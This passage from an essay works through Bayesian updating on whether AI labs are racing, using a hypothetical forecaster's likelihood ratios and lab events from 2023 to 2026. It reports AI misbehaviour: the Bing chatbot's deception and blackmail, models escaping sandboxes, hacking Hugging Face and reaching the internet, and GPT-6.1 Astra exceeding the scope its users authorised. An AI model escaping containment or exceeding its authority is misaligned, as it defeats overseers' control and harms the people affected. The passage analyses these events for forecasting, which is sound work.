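- mild: 400 × 0.10 = 40
- strong: 300 × 0.30 = 90
- extreme: 200 × 0.60 = 120

This leaves 250 futures. The mild race, which had been the likeliest of the three, now has a probability of 40/250, or 16%. The strong race has 36% and the extreme race 48%. Her new estimate of catastrophe is

0.16 × 15% + 0.36 × 45% + 0.48 × 60% = 47.4%.

Ruth predicted the race with 90% confidence, but she still has to raise her estimate by 14.9 points. Only 2.5 of those points come from the fact of racing. If she dismissed the whole episode because she had always expected a race, she would be ignoring the other 12.4.

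If the year had passed without such an incident, she would have kept the other 650 race futures: 360 mild, 210 strong and 80 extreme. On average, 196.5 of these end in catastrophe, or 30.2%. A year of racing in which no lab visibly follows a rival downwards should therefore leave her a little less worried than she was before the race. The two possible results average to 35%, as they must, when weighted by their probabilities given a race, which are 250/900 for seeing the incident and 650/900 for not seeing it.

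Now take a different piece of news. In place of the lowered safeguard, Ruth sees a lab delay its flagship release for safety reasons. She thinks that this has a chance of 0.40 in a mild race, 0.15 in a strong one and 0.05 in an extreme one. The surviving futures number 160, 45 and 10, and the estimate is

(160 × 15% + 45 × 45% + 10 × 60%) / 215 = 23.4%.

Her estimate falls by 9.1 points from the original 32.5%, although her prediction of a race came true.

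| What Ruth has learned | None | Mild | Strong | Extreme | Estimate of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 32.5% |
| There is a race | 0% | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 35.0% |
| A race, and a lab lowers a safeguard because a rival did | 0% | 16.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% | 47.4% |
| A race, and no lab does so | 0% | 55.4% | 32.3% | 12.3% | 30.2% |
| A race, and a lab delays a flagship release for safety | 0% | 74.4% | 20.9% | 4.7% | 23.4% |

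These sums treat each act as evidence about the race level alone, so the estimates of 15%, 45% and 60% stay fixed. That may be wrong for a delayed release, because a lab may hold a system back after its testers find something alarming. In that case Ruth has learned both that the lab was willing to wait and that the system is more dangerous than she thought, and the second should raise her estimate at every level. If it raised each estimate by about half, to roughly 22%, 67% and 90%, it would cancel the good news and leave her back at 35%. She therefore needs to know why the lab delayed the release before she takes the delay as reassuring.

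### When the race starts early

Two equally intense races can start years apart, so speed should be considered separately from degree. An early start matters because it leaves less time for safety work. A race is much less dangerous if researchers finish learning how to control very capable systems before those systems exist.

For example, at the beginning of 2022 Ruth believes that the necessary research will take until about 2032, and that very capable systems will arrive about six years after the labs begin to race. A race that starts in 2028 would bring those systems in 2034, two years after the research is done. A race that starts in 2023 would bring them in 2029, three years before it is done.

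She isn't certain of any of these dates, so her estimates are less extreme than the story suggests. She might, for example, think that a race, if it happens, has a 30% chance of starting before 2025 and a 70% chance of starting later, and put the chance of catastrophe at 49% for an early race and 29% for a late one. The average is 0.3 × 49% + 0.7 × 29% = 35%, which matches her other figures. If the labs start racing in 2023, her estimate rises from 32.5% to 49%. Most of the rise comes from the date, because she had given a race a 90% chance but a race before 2025 only a 27% chance (0.9 × 0.3). If no race had started by the beginning of 2025, her estimate would have fallen to about 26%, though she would still have thought that a race would probably come.

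Some researchers worry about lead time. *What's the short timeline plan?*, written by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls it plausible that by 2027 AI could replace a top researcher at a leading lab with no loss in capabilities, and complains of a lack of detailed public plans for making such a future safe. On that timeline, a few years' difference in when the race began could use up most of the time available.

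An early start doesn't always leave less time for safety research, though. If the supply of chips fixes the arrival date at 2034 whatever the labs do, a race that begins in 2023 doesn't shorten the researchers' time. It might even help, if the publicity brings money and people into safety work and the researchers finish in 2030. Ruth should revise her estimate of the gap between when the systems arrive and when the research is ready, and the start of the race is only partial evidence about that gap. She should also be wary of adding the 14 points for speed to the 12.4 points for the lowered safeguard, because races that start early may also tend to be hard ones, in which case the two figures partly count the same thing.

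### Improbable details

Any real event comes with details that nobody predicted. When a lab lowers a safeguard, it will be a particular lab, on a particular day, with a particular executive explaining the decision in a post of a particular length. Ruth would have given that full description a probability of perhaps one in many millions in advance. That low probability does not by itself call for a large update.

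Baras (2019), in *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?*, begins with a pair of dice that show why it need not. One die, rolled ten times, gives 1642346124. The other gives 5555555555. If both dice are fair, the two sequences are equally improbable, at one in 6^10, or about one in 60 million. Yet only the fives make us suspicious. On one account that Baras examines, which goes back to the philosopher Paul Horwich, the difference lies in the alternatives. A die weighted to land on five would make the run of fives very probable, and no comparable alternative comes to mind for the jumble. (Baras ends up criticising this as a general theory of what calls for explanation, but for Ruth's purposes it points to the right calculation.)

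The calculation uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. The run of fives is about 60 million times more probable with a die that always lands on five than with a fair one. Someone who had thought that only one die in a million was loaded this way should afterwards be about 98% sure that this one is. A suspicious person could also imagine a die rigged to produce exactly 1642346124, and the ratio would be just as large. But before the roll there was no reason to single out that die from the 60 million others they could have imagined.

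Most details of a lab's conduct are like the jumble. Suppose the announcement has a one in ten thousand chance of falling on a Tuesday, running to 1,900 words and carrying a vice-president's signature, whether the race is mild, strong or extreme. Ruth multiplies the 40, 90 and 120 futures by the same one in ten thousand, so their proportions don't change and her estimate stays at 47.4%.

A detail is evidence about the level of racing when its probability differs from one level to another. Suppose the lab that lowers the safeguard is the one with the best reputation for caution. Ruth might think that, if some lab lowers it, the chance that it is this one is 5% in a mild race, 20% in a strong one and 30% in an extreme one. Her 40, 90 and 120 futures become 2, 18 and 36, and the estimate rises to 53.6%. Although none of the three percentages is high, the detail is informative because 30% is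 six times 5%.

Baras gives a purer example of this in a footnote. A person is 90% confident of some background assumption and then observes something that had a probability of only one in a thousand. Their confidence drops to 50%. These figures imply that the observation had a probability of just 0.5% even if the assumption was false. It was improbable either way, but it was nine times more probable if the assumption was false than if it was true, which makes it strong evidence against the assumption.

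Surprise is a poor guide to this ratio. Baras points out that winning a million dollars in a lottery would greatly surprise him but give him no reason to think it was anything but chance. Baras and Na’aman later argue in *What Makes Something Surprising?* that surprise is a fitting response to what is both unexpected and significant to the person concerned, and that the significance can be personal, moral or aesthetic as well as epistemic. Nobody is surprised by the exact distance between their face and the screen, even though they didn't expect it, because it isn't significant to them. If they are right, a forecaster who used to work at the cautious lab, or who admired it, may well feel a fitting shock when it lowers a safeguard. But part of that shock would reflect what the lab meant to her, and she would have to exclude that part when estimating the ratio.

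A low probability is a warning by itself only when it is far lower than expected. Arbital's *Strictly confused* describes a person who expects to assign a likelihood of about 1% to whatever exact observation comes up, and then sees something to which they had assigned 0.000001%. This person has grounds to suspect that the right hypothesis isn't on the list, even without a better one in mind. Baras similarly notes that the Bayesian framework has no good way to represent an explanation that nobody has thought of yet. If the labs did something that was wildly improbable in every row of Ruth's table, such as merging into one company and handing it to a government, she should add a row rather than simply pick the one that made it least improbable.

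### Credit for having predicted the race

People who argued for years that AI would probably end in disaster, and that the labs would race on the way there, can fairly say that the second claim came true. Whether that makes the first claim more credible depends on what other theories predicted.

Compare two theories. On the pessimistic one, advanced AI is such a large prize that hardly anyone will hold back for safety, and the outcome is likely to be catastrophic. The other is a plain model of commercial competition, in which AI companies rush their products out for the same reasons as companies in other industries and the outcome is usually tolerable. Say that the pessimistic theory gave racing a probability of 95% and the commercial model gave it 90%. For someone who began with even odds between them, the probability of the pessimistic theory after the race begins is

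0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51.4%.

The pessimistic theory gains 1.4 points. Even if it had assigned racing a probability of 100%, it would have reached only 52.6%, because the commercial model already assigned racing 90%. If the commercial model had assigned 99%, the pessimistic theory would have fallen to 49% despite predicting racing correctly.

The eclipse of 1919 counted for so much because few physicists had expected the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013), an observation that was already certain gives a theory no support. The race between the labs was close to certain on both of these theories, so it was a weak test of either. The test was also lopsided. Restraint by the labs had a 5% chance under the pessimistic theory and a 10% chance under the commercial model, so it would have lowered the pessimistic theory's probability by nearly 17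 points, from 50% to 33%, whereas a race would raise it by only 1.4 points. Yudkowsky says in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* that one can seek evidence to test a theory but never to confirm it. A pessimist who waited for the race in the hope of vindication was relying on a test that could weaken the theory much more than strengthen it.

Suppose our forecaster with even odds puts the probability of catastrophe at 60% if the pessimistic theory is true and at 5% if the commercial model is, with or without a race. Her overall estimate is 32.5%, and it rises to 33.2% when the race begins. In this example, the argument "they were right about the race, so we should believe them about extinction" justifies an increase of about 0.7 percentage points.

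The same prediction supports the pessimistic theory much more strongly against a different rival. Some people thought before 2023 that the labs could solve the problem by cooperating. If someone took this further and gave racing only a 30% chance, the race would raise the pessimistic theory from 50% to 76% against that view alone. Starting with one-third on each of the three theories, the race brings the pessimistic theory to 44%, the commercial model to 42% and the cooperative view to 14%. Pessimists can fairly say that events have supported them against those who expected cooperation, and economists can say the same with almost as much justification.

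The dispute is therefore about the commercial model's 90%, and a pessimist has grounds to be suspicious of it. We already know that the labs are racing, and anyone can adjust a model of competition after the fact until it yields racing with near certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a respectable case of explaining something already known. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit before general relativity explained it, and Einstein stressed that he had derived it without any special assumptions. On one line of argument, that is why the success counted, since a false theory would have been unlikely to yield the right figure unless someone had tailored it to do so. The commercial model should have to pass the same test, based on what it implied in, say, 2021.

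The answer depends on what "racing" means, as it did with Miles Brundage's comments from 2015. If racing only means competing, both theories made it nearly certain, so it favors neither. If it means giving up safety for speed, a commercial model along Brundage's lines, in which customers may reward the more careful companies, might have given it a 60% probability. The probability of the pessimistic theory would then rise from 50% to 61%, a modest gain.

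Most people are likely to make these updates too large when the evidence is weak and too small when it is strong. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people a simple task in which two states of the world were equally likely and a signal, with one of 16 strengths, pointed to one of them. When the signal should have moved people from 50% to less than 60%, they moved too far, and with very weak signals they behaved as if the evidence were twice as strong as it was. When it should have moved them to two-thirds or more, they didn't move far enough. The change from overreaction to underreaction came at about 64%. The same pattern appeared in sports betting and stock-market option prices, so it isn't only a product of artificial experiments with small rewards.

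The curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their results roughly suggests that people would overreact to the arrival of a predicted race between labs and underreact to evidence about how bad it is. The confirmed prediction is a very weak signal that should move belief only to 51.4%. The curve puts the typical response at about 52.4%, a shift well over one and a half times as large as it should be. Seeing a lab lower a safeguard because a rival did is six times as probable in an extreme race as in a mild one, but on the same curve people would respond as if it were only about four times as probable.

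To tell the pessimistic theory from the commercial model, we need an event that is more likely under one than the other. Suppose an accident with an AI system costs the whole industry customers. Under a plain commercial model, the labs would probably become more careful, because carelessness now loses them business, and the chance of continued racing might be 20%. Under the pessimistic theory, it might be 70%. Starting from even odds, the probability of the pessimistic theory would rise to 78% if the labs kept racing and fall to 27% if they became more careful. Either result would be much stronger evidence than the race itself was.

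A pessimist may reply that the theory never depended on the race for support, and this could well be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a hypothesis's overall probability from how much a given piece of evidence raises it. A positive test for a rare disease can greatly raise the probability of illness and still leave it low. Similarly, someone may have excellent reasons for thinking that advanced AI is likely to end in catastrophe, perhaps drawn from how the systems learn or behave in tests, and learn almost nothing more from seeing companies compete.

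## Working through lab conduct from 2023 to 2026

Ruth has so far worked with invented incidents. Real ones are harder because nobody can say confidently how probable a given event was in a mild, a strong and an extreme race. She can usually estimate only a rough ratio, so it helps to group strong and extreme races together as hard races. Of her 900 futures with a race, 500 contain a hard one, and 255 of those (51%) end in catastrophe. The other 400 contain a mild race, and 60 of those (15%) end in catastrophe.

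An event that is twice as probable in a hard race as in a mild one has a likelihood ratio of 2. Observing it changes the odds of a hard race from 500:400 to 1,000:400, so the probability of a hard race rises from 56% to 71% and Ruth's estimate of catastrophe rises from 35% to 40.7%. An event with a ratio of one half lowers her estimate from 35% to 28.8%.

Ruth learns from the first event, the search contest, that there is a race, so she updates on it from her original 32.5%. She updates on each later event from 35%, as if it were the only news since the race began. Several of these later events share causes, so multiplying their ratios would count some evidence twice. The ratios and probabilities are illustrative.

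### The search contest of February 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on an OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing, and its chief executive declared that the race had started. Google, already in its "Code Red", announced a rival chatbot the same week. Carlsmith counted both the race and the Bing chatbot, which had briefly produced deception, manipulation and blackmail, among the things that had gone as the worriers feared. He did not think this was the most worrying kind of misbehavior, but he hardly counted it as good news.

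A forecaster who expected a race could learn little here about direction. If Ruth accepts that Microsoft gave up some safety by releasing a chatbot in that condition, she rules out the futures without a race, and her estimate rises from 32.5% to 35%. If she thinks the two companies merely competed, she learns less, since almost everyone expected that.

The date was more of a surprise, since Ruth had put the chance of a race before 2025 at only 27%. By her figures for speed, a race in 2023 raises her estimate from 35% to 49%. That is the top of the range, and it assumes that competition over search engines brings very capable systems forward by years. If the supply of chips determines when those systems arrive, her estimate stays at 35%.

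Carlsmith also noted that the public had been more sympathetic to worries about AI than some pessimists expected. This hopeful surprise came in the same few months. A forecaster who counts the race but not the sympathy understates her evidence in the way Draper complained about.

The labs were also quick to connect their chatbots to the internet. Bing's chatbot could search the web from the start, and in March 2023 OpenAI introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT and the new model behind it, GPT-4, browse pages and use other companies' services. This dismayed people who had hoped labs would keep powerful systems in a "box", an isolated environment from which a system can't act on the outside world.

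People then argued about what anyone had predicted. Yudkowsky had maintained since the early 2000s that a box would not hold a system much smarter than its keepers, and he had persuaded many people in AI safety. When the labs didn't use boxes, critics found the safety community's complaints odd, because it had spent years explaining that boxes fail and had hardly ever asked anyone to use one. A few researchers had wanted to ask. One proposal was to train a model on data that left out humans and computers, test it in a sealed environment, and sell the games and artwork it produced. This would have earned less than a chatbot on the open web, but safety researchers could have studied the system and wiped its memory whenever they liked. Colleagues dismissed the idea at first because they thought the most capable systems would get out anyway, and some of them warmed to it only after they saw what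 the companies did instead.

"No box will hold" is a claim about what happens if a lab uses a box, not about whether labs will try one. So someone who had argued for years that boxes fail can't say on that basis that she had already accounted for the plugins. She may not need to, because if a box is worthless, doing without one adds no danger. The researchers who wanted sealed environments thought a box would give people more time, so for them the plugins were a real loss. The size of their update depends on how likely they had thought it was that labs would try a box.

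The quick connection of GPT-4 to the internet is weak evidence about how hard the labs were racing. A careful company might have done the same if it thought the model could do little harm by browsing. Ruth might put the chance of a quick connection at 60% in a mild race and 80% in a hard one, a likelihood ratio of 1.3, which raises her probability of a hard race to 37.5%. Someone who thinks a careful company would have waited a year for outside tests could defend a ratio of 2, while someone who thinks the systems were harmless would use a ratio of 1.

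### Promises and escape clauses

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for "superalignment" over the next four years. Superalignment was its name for the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the superalignment team with Jan Leike. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised computing power.

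Ruth should treat this as two pieces of news, because the promise was evidence as well. If a lab has a 30% chance of making such a promise in a mild race and a 20% chance in a hard one, hearing the promise lowers her estimate from 35% to 31.4%. If a lab that has made the promise has a 30% chance of abandoning it within a year in a mild race and a 70% chance in a hard one, her estimate rises to 38.8% when OpenAI abandons it.

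The second update is 7.4 points, but about half of it only reverses the first. Someone who dismissed the promise in 2023 as publicity never made the first update, and she shouldn't make the full second update in 2024 either, since she should have expected a promise made for publicity to lapse.

Another explanation of the team's end has little to do with racing. Sutskever had joined the board members who dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, and Altman returned within days. A team led by Sutskever might not have survived that at any company, however fast or slowly the company was moving. A ratio from 1 to 3 seems defensible for the promise and its end together.

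OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which capabilities the company regards as dangerous and what safeguards they require. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust those requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

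This is evidence about how hard the race is. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, and OpenAI, a leading company, reserved the right to do something similar. But the clause only permits this, whereas in Ruth's earlier example a lab actually lowered a safeguard because a rival did. A company that takes safety seriously also has a reason to state in advance when it would relax its safeguards, since the alternative is to relax them without telling anyone. If Ruth gives such a clause a 30% chance in a mild race and 50% in a hard one, her probability of a hard race rises to 39.3%. Likelihood ratios from 1.2 to 2.5 look reasonable. If OpenAI ever uses the clause, Ruth should move less than she would have without it, because she will already have counted part of that news.

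Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a reputation for caution since former OpenAI employees founded it. It pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

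The change is evidence about how hard the race is, and the identity of the company can also be informative. Forecasters who all expected a race could still have disagreed widely about whether the pledge would be dropped. In 2023, a cynic might have put the chance at 80%, and somebody who joined Anthropic because of the pledge might have said 10%. Ruth could put it at 20% in a mild race and 50% in a hard one, which gives 37% overall and a likelihood ratio of 2.5. Her estimate then moves to 42.3%. The ratio might be as high as 4 if she thinks a cautious company would abandon its central promise only under severe pressure, or as low as 1.2 if she thinks the promise never bound anyone and Anthropic had merely made its wording honest.

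Anthropic's next actions favour the lower end. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a techtrenches.dev article that is otherwise scathing about Anthropic, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote on X that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The hold began in the same month that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which counts against treating a company's policy documents as a direct measure of its conduct.

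### When the labs stopped training

In the late summer of 2026, the labs held back. A forecaster who had raised her probability of a race because of the clause and the dropped pledge has to ask whether this restraint should lower it.

In July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, an article for TIME, that the company was moving resources to safety and had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment where OpenAI was testing it. Axios put the pause at two weeks. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

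Then in September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, as The Jakarta Post reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The second pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI then moved to offline training environments, a form of boxing, three and a half years after the plugins.

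Few people would have forecast these pauses in 2022. None of these models was the kind of system Cotra had in mind, one that could defeat all of humanity. Still, the pauses look more like the slowdown many of her colleagues hoped for than the "racing forward" she assumed.

One reply is that the incidents forced OpenAI to stop. Its models had broken into another company's computers, and any business would stop work to fix a fault like that, so the pauses are not evidence of restraint.

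To test the reply, Ruth can ask what she would have thought if OpenAI had gone on training. Suppose that after such an incident a lab pauses with a probability of 90% in a mild race and 60% in a hard one. (The 60% averages a strong race, in which a lab would usually pause, and an extreme one, in which it usually would not.) The probability that it carries on is then 10% in a mild race and 40% in a hard one, a ratio of 4, and carrying on would have raised her estimate to 45%. The ratio for a pause is 0.67, which lowers her estimate to 31.4%. She thought a pause 73% likely, and 0.73 × 31.4 plus 0.27 × 45 comes to 35, which must equal her estimate before the news. If carrying on would have alarmed her, stopping must reassure her at least a little, or she is making the same mistake as Spee's judges, who counted opposite findings as evidence for the same conclusion.

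The reply is stronger as a point about the size of the update. Eleven days is a short time, and a lab in a hard race might well accept the loss to avoid another scandal. If we use 95% and 85% instead of 90% and 60%, Ruth's probability falls only to 34%. In its statement *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI later described the September pause as coming "at a real competitive cost", but the company has an obvious interest in describing it that way.

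If models escape more often from labs that rush their security work, the escapes are evidence of a hard race and could offset the pause, which is evidence against one. But this depends on what caused the escapes. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own escapes on an outside testing partner that left the internet connected against instructions, a mistake that can happen even when a lab isn't rushing.

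### News that reaches the estimate by two routes

The calculations so far have treated each event only as evidence about the race level. An escape from a sandbox is also evidence about AI systems, and it may change how dangerous Ruth thinks each level of racing is. Her estimate depends on both the race level and the danger at each level, and the same event can raise one and lower the other.

After the August pause, the first route lowers Ruth's estimate from 35% to 31.4%. If the escape makes her think that catastrophe is more likely by the same factor at every race level, she multiplies the 31.4% by that factor. A factor of about 1.12 brings her back to 35%, and anything larger leaves her more worried than before, even though she now thinks the race is milder.

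The second route is subject to conservation of expected evidence too, so the effect of an escape depends on how strongly Ruth expected one. She found the old argument against boxes convincing, and had given an 80% chance to a serious escape by the end of 2026. Her colleague Martin had given it 30%. Both think the danger at every race level is 1.5 times as high if such an escape happens as if it doesn't. The escape raises Ruth's estimate of the danger at each level by only 7%, because she had already counted most of its effect, and raises Martin's by 30%. If they agree about everything else, including what the pause shows about the race, Ruth ends at 33.6% and Martin at 40.9%. Ruth is now less worried than she was before the escape and the pause, and Martin is more worried, but neither has made a mistake.

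GPT-6.1 Astra is a similar case. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised.

In Ruth's earlier example of a delayed flagship release, she didn't know the reason for the delay. Here she knows that the model failed such tests, so she has to estimate how likely a lab is to withhold it. She might say 90% in a mild race and 50% in a hard one. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.56, which lowers her estimate to 29.8%. If the failed tests also raise the danger at every level by about 18%, her estimate returns to its starting value.

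How much restraint the decision took depends partly on what was wrong with the model. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) distinguishes a model that gives poor answers, which has a quality problem, from one that exploits weaknesses or conceals what it is doing, which has a control problem. An agent that exceeds its authority has both problems. Customers who let an agent into their email and accounts don't want it to do things they didn't authorize, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back even if it cared little about catastrophe. On that reading, the ratio is near 0.8. If Ruth thinks most companies under pressure would have released the model with a warning, she could lower the ratio to 0.4.

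### Talk of a slower pace

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked companies to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with the same access as employees, and asked democratic governments and the industry to govern the pace of AI together. He also wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. A day earlier, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) had described a staff meeting at which Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, so a slower pace may have looked like less of a sacrifice than usual.

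A lab gives up little by making speeches, however hard it is racing. A leading company that is racing hard can even gain from calling for a general slowdown, because rules that bind everyone help to preserve its lead. The offers also came with conditions. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of Anthropic's share registration document, concludes that the company will admit evaluators on its own but regards the rest of the programme as useless unless the whole industry joins in. A company that promises to slow down if everyone else does gives up nothing until everyone else agrees. Ruth might think such an essay 50% likely in a mild race and 40% likely in a hard one, which takes her to 33%. A likelihood ratio of 1 would be just as easy to defend.

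The pledge on evaluators is better evidence because outsiders can check it. Altman matched it on the day of the essay. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. In a later post, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he extends the complaint to the labs generally, which are reluctant to reveal their intellectual property. Ruth would expect roughly this much partial delivery after two months whether the race was mild or hard, so it changes her estimate very little.

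But the evaluators can also produce new evidence. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, agreed with Anthropic in October to assess its models and safety practices. In November it published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. If very capable systems arrive sooner than Ruth expected, the gap between their arrival and the completion of the safety research widens. Anthropic's openness may lower her estimate slightly, and METR's findings may raise it by more.

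### A delay without an incident

The reply about forced pauses is harder to apply to Anthropic's most recent decision. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large amount of data.) Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the work was not good enough by January.

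He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to security, safety and monitoring, with more than 100 other employees to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). A month before the essay, in its share filing of 26 October, it had told prospective investors that it had postponed pretraining for more than a month, and warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. The filing is better evidence than an essay because a false statement in it would carry legal risk.

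According to the post on techtrenches.dev, Anthropic's schedule did change, but the change probably doesn't show much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Meanwhile, the company kept releasing products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. A commenter under a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would probably bring out a whistleblower. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research has continued throughout.

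There were also commercial reasons for the delay. The weights are among Anthropic's most valuable property, and a company that cared only about profit would also want to protect them from thieves. In the filing, Anthropic also described how four of its models had reached outside computer systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. Those earlier incidents could have influenced the delay even if no incident triggered it.

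Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic itself will decide what counts as safety research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Global News sees the difference as a sign of the commercial pressure on Anthropic. Still, a lab in an extreme race would choose not to wait at all.

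Some evidence from the filing points the other way. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic also warned its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton professor David Hsu says Anthropic wants investors to pay for a race towards greater autonomy even though it admits that its safety work may not keep up. Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, so the warnings are weaker evidence than the business plan.

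These facts fit together if Anthropic is willing to slow down only as far as it can without losing its place. One LessWrong commenter defends that position. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it gets there first and 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone would then be a bad choice, and the sensible speed is close to everyone else's. A company that reasons this way will take six weeks when it believes it can do so without losing its place. That makes an extreme race less likely but is compatible with a mild or strong one.

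Ruth might give a voluntary delay of this kind a 35% chance in a mild race and 15% in a hard one. That ratio of 0.43 lowers her probability of a hard race from 35% to 27.6%, the largest fall on her central figures for any of these events. A reader convinced by the sceptics would put the ratio near 0.9 and hardly change their estimate. The dispute is mostly about whether Anthropic lost anything by delaying, and more evidence could settle that. If pretraining starts in January and Anthropic has fallen behind its rivals by the spring, the lower ratio will look more accurate.

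A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the statement that mentioned the cost of the September pause. They proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each new threshold. They also complained about making safety decisions without knowing whether other labs kept to comparable standards, very nearly the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described in 2019. As a first step, OpenAI published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time, although rivals could learn from it. The proposals are talk, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. The published figures did give rivals information, but in most versions of the 2013 model, teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, so it isn't clear that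 Ruth should welcome the disclosure.

### The events side by side

The table gives the probability that a forecaster with Ruth's figures would have assigned to each event, given a race, and the range of likelihood ratios for a hard race against a mild one. The changes are in percentage points from a starting value of 35%, or 32.5% in the top row. They cover the race level and, in the top row, also the date. The last column shows which events also bear on how dangerous the systems are.

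| Event | Component | Probability beforehand | Likelihood ratio | Change in estimate | Worry about the systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search contest, February 2023 | Direction and speed | 90% for a race, 27% for one before 2025 | Not used | +2.5, or up to +16.5 if the early date matters | Up slightly, from Bing's behaviour |
| Chatbots connected to the internet, 2023 | Detail, some degree | 71% | 1 to 2 | 0 to +5.7 | Little change |
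| Superalignment promise and its end, 2023–24 | Degree | 48% for the end, once OpenAI had promised | 1 to 3 for both together | 0 to +8.4 | No change |
| Preparedness Framework clause, 2025 | Degree | 41% | 1.2 to 2.5 | +1.6 to +7.3 | No change |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026 | Degree and detail | 37% | 1.2 to 4 | +1.6 to +10 | No change |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September 2026 | Degree | 73%, given the incidents | 0.67 to 0.9 | −3.6 to −0.9 | Up, by more for those who had not expected escapes |
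| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Degree | 44% | 0.8 to 1 | −2 to 0 | Little change |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | Degree | 68%, given the failed tests | 0.4 to 0.8 | −8 to −2 | Up |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, October and November 2026 | Degree | 24% | 0.4 to 0.9 | −8 to −0.9 | Little change |

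## Adding up several events without counting the same evidence twice

So far Ruth has taken the events one at a time, but a forecaster has to combine them. If she multiplies all their likelihood ratios together, she will usually overreact to a run of bad or good headlines, because many of the headlines share a cause.

Suppose a lab halves the time it spends on safety tests, and a month later its head of testing resigns. Ruth starts with a 32.5% probability of catastrophe. She thinks each event, taken alone, is three times as likely in futures that end in catastrophe as in those that don't. (The ratios for real events instead compared a hard race with a mild one.) Her starting odds are 0.481 to 1, and multiplying them by 3 for each event gives 4.33 to 1, or 81%.

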